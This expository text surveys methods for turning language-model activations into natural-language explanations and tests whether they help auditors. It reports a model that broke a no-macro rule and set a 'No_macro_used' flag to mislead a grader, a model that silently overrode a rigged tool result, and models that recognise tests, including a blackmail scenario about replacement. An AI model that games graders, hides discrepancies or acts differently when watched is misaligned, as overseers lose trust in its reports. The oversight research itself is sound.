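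The classifiers recovered the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure with an AUC of at least 0.81 where Sood could measure it. They were much worse at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer. For the two kinds of pressure that Sood examined most closely on these questions, the AUC was 0.60 and 0.58, no better than that of a classifier given only the answer. Linear probes on the same activations reached 0.68 and 0.86, so at least in the second case, the activation contained a fair amount of information about the pressure's influence that the explanation did not convey.

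Sood suspected that the reward was responsible and tested this by adding a sentence to 200 explanations for each model. The sentence either stated correctly whether the user's opinion had swayed the model, stated the opposite, or said something irrelevant. Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and slightly worse with either than with the irrelevant one. If the reconstructor can't use the fact, the reward doesn't favor explanations that report it.

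The result fits that account but doesn't establish it. The added sentences were unlike anything in the reconstructor's training data, and it may have been unable to interpret them. Sood also ran this test on a different set of questions, with only 32 distinct claims. On those questions, the original explanations already predicted, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92, whether the model had been swayed, so the extra sentence may have added little new information.

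Sood had planned to use a language model as the judge, and first tested it by planting a unique word in every explanation of a swayed answer and in no others. Noticing the word would have allowed a perfect score, but the judge chose correctly in 43% of the Qwen pairs and 70.5% of the Gemma pairs. This doesn't undermine the counts of false claims, because comparing a stated claim with a passage is easier than spotting an unexplained pattern across texts. But when a judge finds no sign of a motive in a set of explanations, it may have missed one.

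## Whether the text reports the activation or the verbalizer's own guesses

A verbalizer that recovers a few words of the passage from the activation can fill in the rest from general knowledge, so a true claim in its explanation need not come from the activation. Researchers can test where claims come from by comparing the verbalizer with a reader who has the text but no activations, or by giving the verbalizer and the target model different knowledge.

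### Facts the verbalizer already knew

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, did both. They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model. They tested Patchscopes and a verbalizer fine-tuned on LatentQA, both older than the natural language autoencoder, on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Ministral. The questions, such as what a country's currency is or which sport an athlete plays, came from a data set that earlier papers had used to show that such methods work.

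As a control, the same model received the original text and the question, with no activations. On Llama, the control and the fine-tuned verbalizer both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral, the control averaged 68%, the verbalizer 61%, and Patchscopes 27%. Good results on these questions are therefore not evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the input.

The verbalizer never sees the input text, so it must get information from the activations, but that information could be just the text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a prompt from its activations, then gave the rebuilt prompt to an ordinary Llama model. Accuracy across the six kinds of question again averaged 64%. When prompts were rebuilt from only one activation, they were worse, and the averages fell to between 23% and 31%, depending on the models used.

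The team fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people but did not train the verbalizer on them, so that only the target had this information. When a person's tastes and country fitted the stereotype suggested by the name, the fine-tuned verbalizer named the country correctly 72% of the time. When the team shuffled these attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, both methods scored zero on everything.

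The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the activations may not have held the facts in an accessible form. In a related test with invented people, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18–38% of the time. The reverse experiment avoids this problem because only the verbalizer had learned about the invented people, so the target's activations could reveal nothing but the name. The fine-tuned verbalizer still gave the right country 12% of the time and the right favourite food 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so chance could explain the 12% but is unlikely to explain the 45%.

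In a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so the two normally have the same knowledge and nobody can tell which one's knowledge an explanation contains. In the secret-word models, the same text produced different explanations depending on the word each model was hiding, which shows that explanations don't depend only on the verbalizer's knowledge. The two results are compatible because "moon" is a familiar concept that a verbalizer can identify in an unfamiliar place, while an invented person's invented favourite dish is a fact absent from its training.

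### Answers rebuilt from nearby words

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) uses the term "text inversion" for recovering the text from an activation and then answering from that text. Activation oracles are especially prone to this because about 600,000 of their million training examples require them to produce words near the activation. If a model has just written "modular arithmetic" and stops to reconsider, an oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may only be repeating those two words.

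A longer account of the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes three tasks in which the answer can't be inferred from the nearby words. In the first, the oracle had to predict the result of a sum before the target model wrote it. It guessed "10" and "12" whether the true result was 138 or −8,369. In the second, the user's stated preference had reversed the target model's answer to a moral question, and the model's chain of thought defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle distinguished these cases from uninfluenced ones with an AUC of at most 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the team tested it on the same data they had trained it on, which inflates the score.

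The third task is the most tightly controlled. The target model received either a complete puzzle or one missing a necessary fact, such as a question about a swimming pool's floor area that omits its length and width. The researchers placed the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", in the model's reasoning on both versions and asked the oracle whether the model lacked information. The oracle's answer was yes for 59% of the complete puzzles and 57% of the incomplete ones, and its answers matched in 53 of 54 pairs. This counts against the oracle only if the activations at those words reflected the model's confusion, which seems likely but is an assumption.

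Jakkli and colleagues also found that the oracle could answer from its own knowledge. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, it answered at least as well without any activations. They recommend this ablation as a standard check. It is easy to run, and passing it shows at least that the activations affect a method's answers.

Activations do matter in some of their tests. When the team pushed a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the push before it showed in the text, but a language model reading the text did not detect it. The team thinks better training could fix many of the failures. So far, *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports only marginal capability gains from new training data, more layers and a better way of inserting activations, although the oracles became much more pleasant to use.

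Natural language autoencoders have no such training on neighbouring words, but recovering the input text can still improve their reconstruction score, which depends heavily on the last few words of the passage. Denamganaï cites a 2026 study by Audrey Anurin which found that the released open autoencoders largely summarise their input.

### Predicting behaviour beyond the prompt

An overseer might not care where a claim came from if it were useful. A practical test of usefulness is whether someone who has read a conversation can predict the model's behavior better after also reading the explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

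In CHIVE, an agent looks through a model's answers to real users' prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour that nobody planted, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that returns random numbers, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

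A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15. The ineffective edits are plausible, since the first agent thought they were worth trying. In some runs, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. Each call to the natural language autoencoder could explain up to 32 token positions.

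None of the three tools improved the predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting prompts and settings for each tool and found no improvement either.

The tools' output sometimes changed Opus's mind for the better, for instance by revealing that the target had memorised an association, but about as often it missed the relevant fact or was misleading. The outputs almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the autoencoder's explanations stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

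Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools succeed on models with planted secrets. A planted secret shows up as a concept that is absent from the conversation, so an auditor can look for words that don't belong there. In the Gemma example, the cause was the parameter names, which were already in the prompt. An explanation that mentioned them would give Opus no new information unless it also described their role.

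The test favours the reader of the prompt, because every cause in it can be removed by editing the prompt. A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested may not be so cleanly removable, and reading the conversation would help less in that case. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader could do, since some of the effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. Still, explaining an odd answer in an ordinary conversation is typical of what people want these tools for, and the autoencoder did not help with it.

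### One true account and eight close rivals

CHIVE measures the whole chain from activation to explanation to an agent's forecast. Denamganaï looked for where information gets lost, using the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and about 95 real conversations for each.

For each conversation, a language model reads the transcript up to the token whose activation the verbalizer will explain. It writes a short true account of one aspect: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user does, or what the assistant does. It then writes rival accounts by changing one or two claims. In one rival, the "reality-shifting adventure" that a user was creating became "time-traveling". The filters keep a rival only if its new words are absent from the transcript, it reads naturally, and a judge with the transcript prefers the true account when the two are shown in either order. The aim was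 eight rivals per lineup, but the filters left many lineups with fewer.

A reader receives some evidence, such as the explanation, and ranks the accounts. Its score is the share of rivals that it places below the true account, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. But a lineup can give itself away. Eight edited sentences may sound slightly less natural than the original, and a reader could pick the original without looking at the evidence. Denamganaï therefore runs every lineup again with the evidence from a different conversation. The score in this second run is the shuffled-evidence floor $F$, and for a score $S$ with the right evidence,

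$$\text{gain}=\frac{S-F}{1-F}.$$

For the judge that read Qwen's explanations, $S$ was 0.615 and $F$ was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. Comparing $S$ with 0.5 instead of $F$ would have made the explanations look more than twice as useful, because most of that difference came from the lineup itself.

An easier kind of lineup uses true accounts of other conversations as the rivals, so the reader only has to identify the right conversation. The gains for Qwen were:

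| Reader | Evidence | Identifying the conversation | Rejecting close rivals | Rejecting close rivals, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Language-model judge | explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| The autoencoder's reconstructor | explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| The autoencoder's reconstructor | activation | 60% | 18% | 2% |
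| Linear probe | activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

As a reader, the reconstructor turns each account into a vector and compares it with either the activation or the vector it makes from the explanation. Its 18% gain disappears when the true account is reworded, so the gain came from wording. The judge's 12% gain remains after rewording, so it probably reflects a small amount of real information about which claims are true. The same judge gained about 25% on Gemma's explanations.

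Readers of the explanation or the activation thus identify the conversation with gains of 58–74%, but fail to tell which of two similar accounts of it is right. A verbalizer that recovered the gist and guessed the rest would produce text like this. But the table also shows that the verbalizer isn't the only cause of the failure, since the probe reads the activation directly and does no better at telling similar accounts apart. The probe tries to predict a numerical summary of the transcript, and when Denamganaï replaced its prediction with the exact summary, the gain rose from 17% to 81%. This fits Dingeto's finding that linear probes recover few specifics from a single activation.

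Denamganaï also compared an activation oracle's answers with the autoencoder's explanations of the same Gemma activations. The oracle answered the request "Describe this text", and a judge broke both its answers and the explanations into short concepts. The explanations did not support 71% of the oracle's concepts, and the oracle's answers did not support 84% of the explanations' concepts. The overlap was still well above that between texts about unrelated conversations, so both methods were responding to something in the activation. Both could also be right, with the oracle describing the conversation and the explanation describing the format of the reply. But an auditor usually could not use one method to confirm the other, because most of their concepts did not match.

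### Why the transcript is a ceiling

Denamganaï proves why the judge with the transcript was bound to win these lineups. Let $Y$ indicate whether an account is true, and suppose that the transcript $T$ determines $Y$. The target model computes the activation $h$ from $T$, and the verbalizer writes the explanation $z$ from $h$ alone, so information about $Y$ passes from $T$ to $h$ to $z$.

Mutual information, written $I(Y;X)$, measures how much learning $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, holds that no step in such a chain can add information about where it began. Hence

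$$I(Y;z)\le I(Y;h)\le I(Y;T)=H(Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the whole of the initial uncertainty. Someone who already has the transcript gains nothing at all from the explanation: $I(Y;z\mid T)=0$. If the question is whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright, the transcript contains the answer, the activation may have kept it, and the explanation can only pass on what the activation kept.

The theorem limits what a text can contain, but not how easily a person can use it. For example, a summary of a very long transcript can save a reader hours without adding any facts. The theorem also assumes that the model's weights were fixed independently of the conversation, which is nearly always true.

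The ceiling doesn't apply to processing-level claims, because they depend on the weights as well as the text. Someone who knew the weights could still, in principle, run the model on the transcript and compute every activation, so they would learn nothing new from the activations. But in practice an overseer can't infer from billions of weights what a model will do with a sentence. For that overseer, activations carry information about the weights that the transcript lacks, such as a secret word learned in fine-tuning. The lineups contained no claims of this kind, so they could not have revealed any advantage from reading activations.

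### Whether a hint caused the answer

Denamganaï's second experiment concerns a fact that can't be determined from the transcript alone. Qwen2.5-7B answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Before some questions, the prompt contains a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, the code of a grading function, or information supposedly obtained by breaking into a system. The hints made the model choose the suggested option 15 to 35 percentage points more often, depending on the hint and the question set.

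Suppose the model answers B to a question when there is no hint. If the professor recommends D and the model then answers D, the hint caused the answer. If the professor recommends B and the model answers B, it would have given that answer anyway. Both transcripts show a hint naming a letter, followed by the model giving that letter. Only the run without the hint distinguishes the two cases, and readers don't see that run, so they must guess whether the hint caused the answer.

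A reader who knows the subject could score 0.82 on one of the two question sets without knowing anything about the model, by saying the hint changed the answer whenever the hint is wrong. This works because a hint that changed the answer always points to a wrong option in this design, while the other hints point to the model's own answer, which is usually right. Denamganaï therefore also scores the readers on questions where every hint is wrong, so this strategy cannot separate the hints that changed the answer from those that did not.

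The activation just before the answer letter contains relevant information. A linear probe separated the two cases with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on Qwen's two question sets, and 0.87 and 0.76 on Gemma's. The Qwen probe reached 0.84 on the questions in the first set where the model's own answer was also wrong, so that knowledge of the subject couldn't help. The explanations of the same activations described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. None of Qwen's 465 explanations or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint. No reader of the explanations gained more than 8%, and the logit lens and an activation oracle did no better.

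At the last token of the hint, the explanations mention its content equally whether or not the hint will change the answer, and a probe at that position is close to chance at predicting whether it will. The explanations leave the hint out at positions where its effect on the answer can be detected in the activation.

The probe could have succeeded by detecting that a hint disagreed with the model, without detecting whether the hint had any influence. The data include hints that disagreed with the model and changed its answer, and hints that agreed with it, but none that disagreed and failed to change its answer. Denamganaï also chose the position, out of nine, where the probe did best, so its scores are partly luck. The explanations still fall short, because they reported neither influence nor disagreement.

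One position may be too few to judge the explanations by, though. Torrielli and colleagues explained every position in four sets of transcripts that contained attacks, lies or secrets. On three of the sets, only 1.3% to 30% of the explanations concerned the threat, depending on the set and the model. A hint's influence might therefore appear at a position that Denamganaï didn't read. However, Opus could choose which positions to read in CHIVE, over a hundred per question, and gained nothing.

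An explanation that doesn't mention a cause gives an overseer poor evidence that the cause was absent. Sood's survey experiment on social pressure also suggested this. A probe did better in both cases, but it needed labelled examples of the cause it was meant to detect.

### Picking out an activation without describing it

Chalnev's cycle-consistent oracle had already shown that these abilities can differ widely. Its descriptions nearly always identified the right activation among 1,000, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the oracle did. Chalnev concluded, as Denamganaï quotes, that the retrieval score mostly confirmed "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

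The gap is less surprising given that singling out one item among 1,000 takes only about ten yes-or-no distinctions ($2^{10}=1024$). Subject, genre, language, tone and the last word or two would easily supply them. If the other 999 candidates include no other word problem about sharing things out, a description with Sarah's marbles in place of Alice's apples still identifies the right activation. The ten distinctions need not involve the names or anything the model computed.

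The same holds for the reconstruction score, which rewards closeness to one activation but doesn't test whether an explanation excludes a false account of it. Denamganaï conjectures that this is why explanations can succeed at identification but fail at discrimination. Two accounts that differ in one claim are almost the same string, so a reconstructor that responds smoothly to text will map them to almost the same activation. Accounts of different conversations differ in many words and map to activations that are far apart. The conjecture has not yet been proved, and Denamganaï thinks its strongest version, that reconstruction training almost never yields explanations that separate true from false accounts, is probably false. That version would fail wherever the truth of a claim makes a large difference to the activation.

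### What an unprompted claim is worth

Much of this evidence concerns methods other than natural language autoencoders. The LatentQA verbalizer that Li and colleagues tested received the activations of the whole prompt, from which it could rebuild nearly all of the text. An autoencoder's verbalizer receives one activation and never sees the context, and rebuilding a prompt from one activation worked much less well. This difference is a fair answer to the objection that the verbalizer copies the prompt, but it does little to answer the objection that it guesses, because a verbalizer that recovers less of the text has more gaps to fill.

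A better defence is that an autoencoder's verbalizer gets the same neutral instruction every time, so if "reward model biases" appears in an explanation, the phrase did not come from an auditor's question. An oracle has to be asked something, and the question often supplies the content of the answer. In Jakkli and colleagues' experiment, the oracle tended to say yes when asked whether a model lacked information.

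One can put a number on the difference. How strongly a claim supports a conclusion depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{the claim appears}\mid\text{it is true})}{P(\text{the claim appears}\mid\text{it is false})}.$$

When the model reasoned freely, the oracle reported missing information in 78% of cases where the puzzle was incomplete and in 59% where nothing was missing. The ratio is 1.3, so such a report is very weak evidence that information was missing. When both versions used identical words, the ratio was about 1. In the secret-word experiment, on text that was the same for every model, the ratio for naming the right secret was about 70 for Gemma-3-12B and about 4 for Qwen. The comparison isn't clean, because a planted word is easier to detect than a passing confusion, but it shows that a rare, unrequested word can be strong evidence.

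An auditor is likely to forget the denominator, which is how often the verbalizer makes a claim when it is false. Even when the instruction is neutral, training biases what a verbalizer writes. Its warm-start texts were Claude's guesses at what a model would be thinking, so some talk of plans and expectations will appear whatever the model is doing. An unprompted statement that the model intends to deceive the user is strong evidence only if the verbalizer rarely writes such things about models that have no such intention. To find out, the auditor has to run the verbalizer on many ordinary activations and count how often such statements appear.

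A claim that passes this test may still add little to what a clever reader would have guessed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using explanations as a source of hypotheses to check by other means. They published four cases in which explanations suggested a cause for strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, apparently because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. This makes the cases weaker evidence of privileged information, but having the right cause among several guesses doesn't give auditors a reason to investigate it first. The explanations saved some work if they helped auditors choose the right hypothesis. Researchers can measure this by giving auditors the same list of guesses with and without the explanations.

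## Evidence from interventions and from audits of production models

The most direct way for an auditor to test a hypothesis about a model is to change the activation and check whether the model behaves as the hypothesis predicts. A natural language autoencoder makes this convenient because its reconstructor turns any text, including an edited explanation, into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited explanations to change a rhyme and to influence a model's choice between odd and even numbers. They also looked for evidence outside the autoencoder to confirm what explanations suggested about strange behaviour in Claude models.

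### From rabbit to mouse

In 2025, a team at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6 and explained the activation at the line break. The explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also included things that weren't in the prompt, such as the heading "Foolish poetry!" and a remark about painting in a white jacket.

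The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and left the rest alone, white jacket included. With $z$ for the original explanation and $z'$ for the edited one, they computed the difference between the two reconstructions and added it to the activation $h$:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z')-\mathrm{AR}(z),\qquad h\;\to\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

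This kind of intervention is called steering, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Here, steering was applied only at the line break and only at the layer the autoencoder explains. The model then wrote the second line as usual.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The team puts the success rate at roughly 50% because many lines were partly incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

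Dividing by $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ makes the size of the push depend on $\alpha$, not on how much the edit changed the reconstruction. Suppose both reconstructions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95. Their difference then has length $\sqrt{2-1.9}\approx0.32$, so a strength of 0.5 exaggerates the edit by more than half. Direct patching avoids this by replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, rescaled only to match the original activation's length. On Opus 4.6, patching did not change the rhyme, possibly because the plan matters more at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or is reconstructed too poorly.

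On Haiku 3.5, patching consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder explained the layer where the 2025 team had located the planning. The edited explanation worked without any exaggeration, which makes this result better evidence than the steering of Opus, but the experiment required knowing the right layer in advance.

These results rule out some relabellings that the reconstruction score can't detect. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had swapped the meanings of "mouse" and "tiger", the edited text would have produced a tiger vector, and the hunger in the target model's output would have been like a tiger's. The swap wouldn't apply to the target model, so its output tests whether the reconstructor uses the word in its ordinary sense.

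These steering results are weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan to write "rabbit", because the reconstructor would turn "mouse" into much the same vector whatever the verbalizer had written. The disappearance of "rabbit" supports the explanation a little, but a strong push towards one rhyme could displace another even if the plan was stored elsewhere. A useful control would add the same vector at a token whose explanation does not mention the rhyme. If "mouse" appeared just as often, the steering result would provide little support for the original explanation.

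### From reward to penalty

Adding a mouse vector might also make the word "mouse" more likely in general, without involving a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where the edit did not name the expected output. The system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The user then asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

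According to the explanations, the model knew that even numbers earned a reward, suspected an alignment test, and had not yet settled on an answer. The team changed references to reward into references to penalty in explanations of the last character of the formula's closing tag. They averaged the resulting vectors over five sampled explanations, added the average at that position, and repeated the procedure ten times with fresh explanations. The share of odd answers rose more than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

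The behaviour is fragile. It changes with the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even the numerical details of the computation, and it does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is also a lenient comparison, since a random direction probably corresponds to little that the model represents. A vector from an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the explanation would be a stricter comparison.

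Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures the model's latent belief about its situation, which comes before its choice of number. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The success of such a prompt would not be evidence of what the model believed before reading it. The steering would work equally well whether the altered state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

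The weaker reading is safer because it assumes less. On either reading, the state at that token influences the choice, and "penalty" pushes it in the expected direction. The experiment supports the ordinary meaning of those two words in the explanations, but it can't show whether "believes" is the right verb.

### Whether a model takes a conversation for a test

A model that detects a safety test may behave better than it would in deployment, and its output may not reveal that it detected the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unstated awareness in transcripts from Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had a grader check the explanation of the activation at each one for awareness of being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation was positive. The grader agreed with two of the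 researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they had graded by hand.

The transcripts came from seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of these 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned being tested. One alignment evaluation gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. The model declined and its output expressed no suspicion, but an explanation contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

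For comparison, the team examined 50 coding transcripts from real use inside Anthropic. The method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, gives rates of 26% for the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let be used in training.

The comparison with real use is essential because of the rule that one explanation in 50 is enough. If the grader wrongly flags a share $p$ of explanations, independently of one another, it will wrongly flag a transcript with probability

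$$1-(1-p)^{50}.$$

An error rate of 0.1% per explanation would affect 5% of transcripts, and 0.5% would affect 22%. The coding sample is too small for a precise estimate, since 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%. A rate just above 5% on an evaluation is therefore not clearly different from the rate in ordinary coding, but a rate of 26% is.

The method also misses cases. On the blackmail evaluation, suspicion appeared more often in the model's responses than in the explanations. Sampling explains part of this gap. If the suspicion occupies 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. But the team found that suspicion was missing even from explanations of tokens next to where the model stated it, which sampling can't explain. They advise using the measure to compare conditions, not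 to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the team tested whether the measure responds to changes that ought to affect it. They compared evaluations with real use, and they also steered the model with a vector computed without the autoencoder. To get this vector, they subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matching prompt which stated that the model was being tested. They then added the vector at every layer. On all six evaluations tested, adding the vector raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share, even where the model never mentioned a test.

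In the remaining test, Claude made the user's messages in eleven evaluations more realistic and left the system prompts unchanged. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed level in all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

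Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but deny that these tests show it to be a belief about being tested. A state that recorded how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it has the format of a benchmark, would respond in the same way. This objection applies especially to the rewritten prompts, because making a prompt realistic also makes it less artificial. The grading also counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, though a model could recognise a familiar format without concluding that it is being tested.

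This rival account explains the steering result less well, because the vector came from a statement about testing and not from exam-style formatting. However, the team added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The explanations may mention tests more often only because the verbalizer detects the added vector, whether or not the unsteered model contained anything like it.

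An experiment could separate the two accounts by varying format and purpose independently. Some prompts would look like exam questions but include good evidence that a real student needed the answer. Others would look like casual messages but follow a notice that the conversation was a test. If the explanations mentioned testing for the casual messages but not for the exam-style questions, that would be evidence against the rival account.

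One could also ask the model afterwards whether it had been tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer explanations of its activations, partly because a deceptive model might lie and partly because the question lets the model combine clues it had not put together while answering. These are good reasons to distrust the model's answer, but they don't help determine whether the model believed it was being tested or was only reacting to the format.

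### An unexpected Russian reply and a rigged calculator

Training data can also confirm a hypothesis. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word does not seem to have been the trigger, because the explanations mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

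The team then counted references to languages in the explanations of five such transcripts, each with a different language. References to the reply's language began well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This control shows that the verbalizer was not simply prone to mentioning foreign languages.

The explanations described a user whose first language was "really" Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed from this that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so malformed data probably taught the model to switch languages. Training without those examples would test this directly.

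Finding the faulty training pairs does less to confirm the explanations' account of the user. A model trained on them might learn to answer in Russian whenever the English reads like a translation from Russian, without representing the user's background. An auditor would look for the same data under either account, so finding it does not favour one over the other.

In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to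 deceive anyone.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. The model's reply drew on both the early answer and the tool's result, but more strongly on the early answer. This supports the claim about the source of the answer, to the extent that the graph is reliable. It does not show whether "deception" was a fair description.

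The same limit applies to every check of this kind. Suppose an explanation contains claim $A$, which predicts the result of a test, and claim $B$, which has no bearing on that result. A successful test raises the probability of $A$ but, if the two claims are independent, leaves the probability of $B$ unchanged. For example, if the test raises the probability of $A$ from 50% to 90%, and $B$ is a specific detail with a 24% chance of being true (the rate in the audit of Opus 4.6), the chance that both are true rises only from 12% to about 22%.

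Claims in one explanation are probably not fully independent, since a verbalizer that reads an activation well may get several things right at once. But a successful intervention based on one claim doesn't show that the others are true. The explanation of the rhyme mentioned a rabbit, which led to a successful intervention, but it also invented a white jacket. The jacket appeared in both the original and the edited text, so its contribution largely cancelled when the team subtracted one reconstruction from the other.

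Readers can easily lose track of which claim a test supported. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a training task without macros, but it used one and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic announced that the method had revealed the model thinking about how to avoid detection. However, the steering experiment on awareness of rewards used a different model, Opus 4.6, in an artificial setting. Its result makes the interpretation of Mythos Preview more plausible but does not test it.

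### Checking a text by running the target model

Another approach drops the reconstructor and uses the target model to score the text. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* with what they call a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). A MAEM takes a direction in the activation space of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a network alters, and writes a passage that should produce that direction when the target model reads it. The passage is an example of what the direction responds to, not a description of the direction.

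Let $h_t(x)$ be the target model's activation at token $t$ of passage $x$. The score for a direction $v$ is the best match anywhere in the passage:

$$s(v,x)=\max_t\,\cos\big(v,h_t(x)\big).$$

The MAEM starts as a copy of the target model, learns from pairs of directions and texts, and then trains by reinforcement learning on this score. The target model's weights stay fixed throughout.

This removes the freedom to relabel, because a fixed target model, unlike a reconstructor, can't learn to undo a swap of texts. In the earlier example with three activations, the Korean chronicle had the activation (1, 0) and the cookbook had (0, 1). If a MAEM wrote a recipe for the chronicle's activation, the target model would be given a recipe, and the score would be about 0 instead of 1.

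Swapping "Joseon" and "Ming" would lower the score by exactly as much as the target model's own activations differ between the two. If the activations are nearly the same, the score will barely change. The remaining ambiguity comes from the activation rather than from a private convention, but a reader still cannot tell which court the passage described.

Another reason many texts can fit one direction is that the score depends on the best-matching token, so the rest of the passage matters only through its effect on that token. One source sentence described a woman who kept her ration book in a drawer after the letters stopped coming. From its final activation, the MAEM wrote about a woman who never spoke of the war, kept a man's coat in the closet and put the letters in a drawer. Recovering the war is impressive because the source never used the word "war", but a reader can't tell from the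 output that the war is essential and the coat is incidental.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained one MAEM, for Qwen3.6-27B. After they subtracted the mean activation, a single passage had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the activation it was meant to reproduce, and the best of 64 passages reached 0.87. The best match found in ten million tokens of web text reached 0.60. The passages read about as naturally as the originals.

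A MAEM's passages tend to resemble one another, which limits what a reader can learn by comparing them. By one measure of diversity, a set of eight amounted to 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for examples from the web. When a language model described features of a sparse autoencoder from MAEM passages, its descriptions covered 38% of other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% when it used examples from the web. The MAEM passages did activate the features, but the descriptions based on them were too narrow.

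For 6.5% of the features tested, none of 64 passages worked. These failures were concentrated among rare features and features that depend on position, for example in a list or table. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a single direction does not determine the context in which such a feature activates. If so, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles should do poorly on the same features, however well they are trained.

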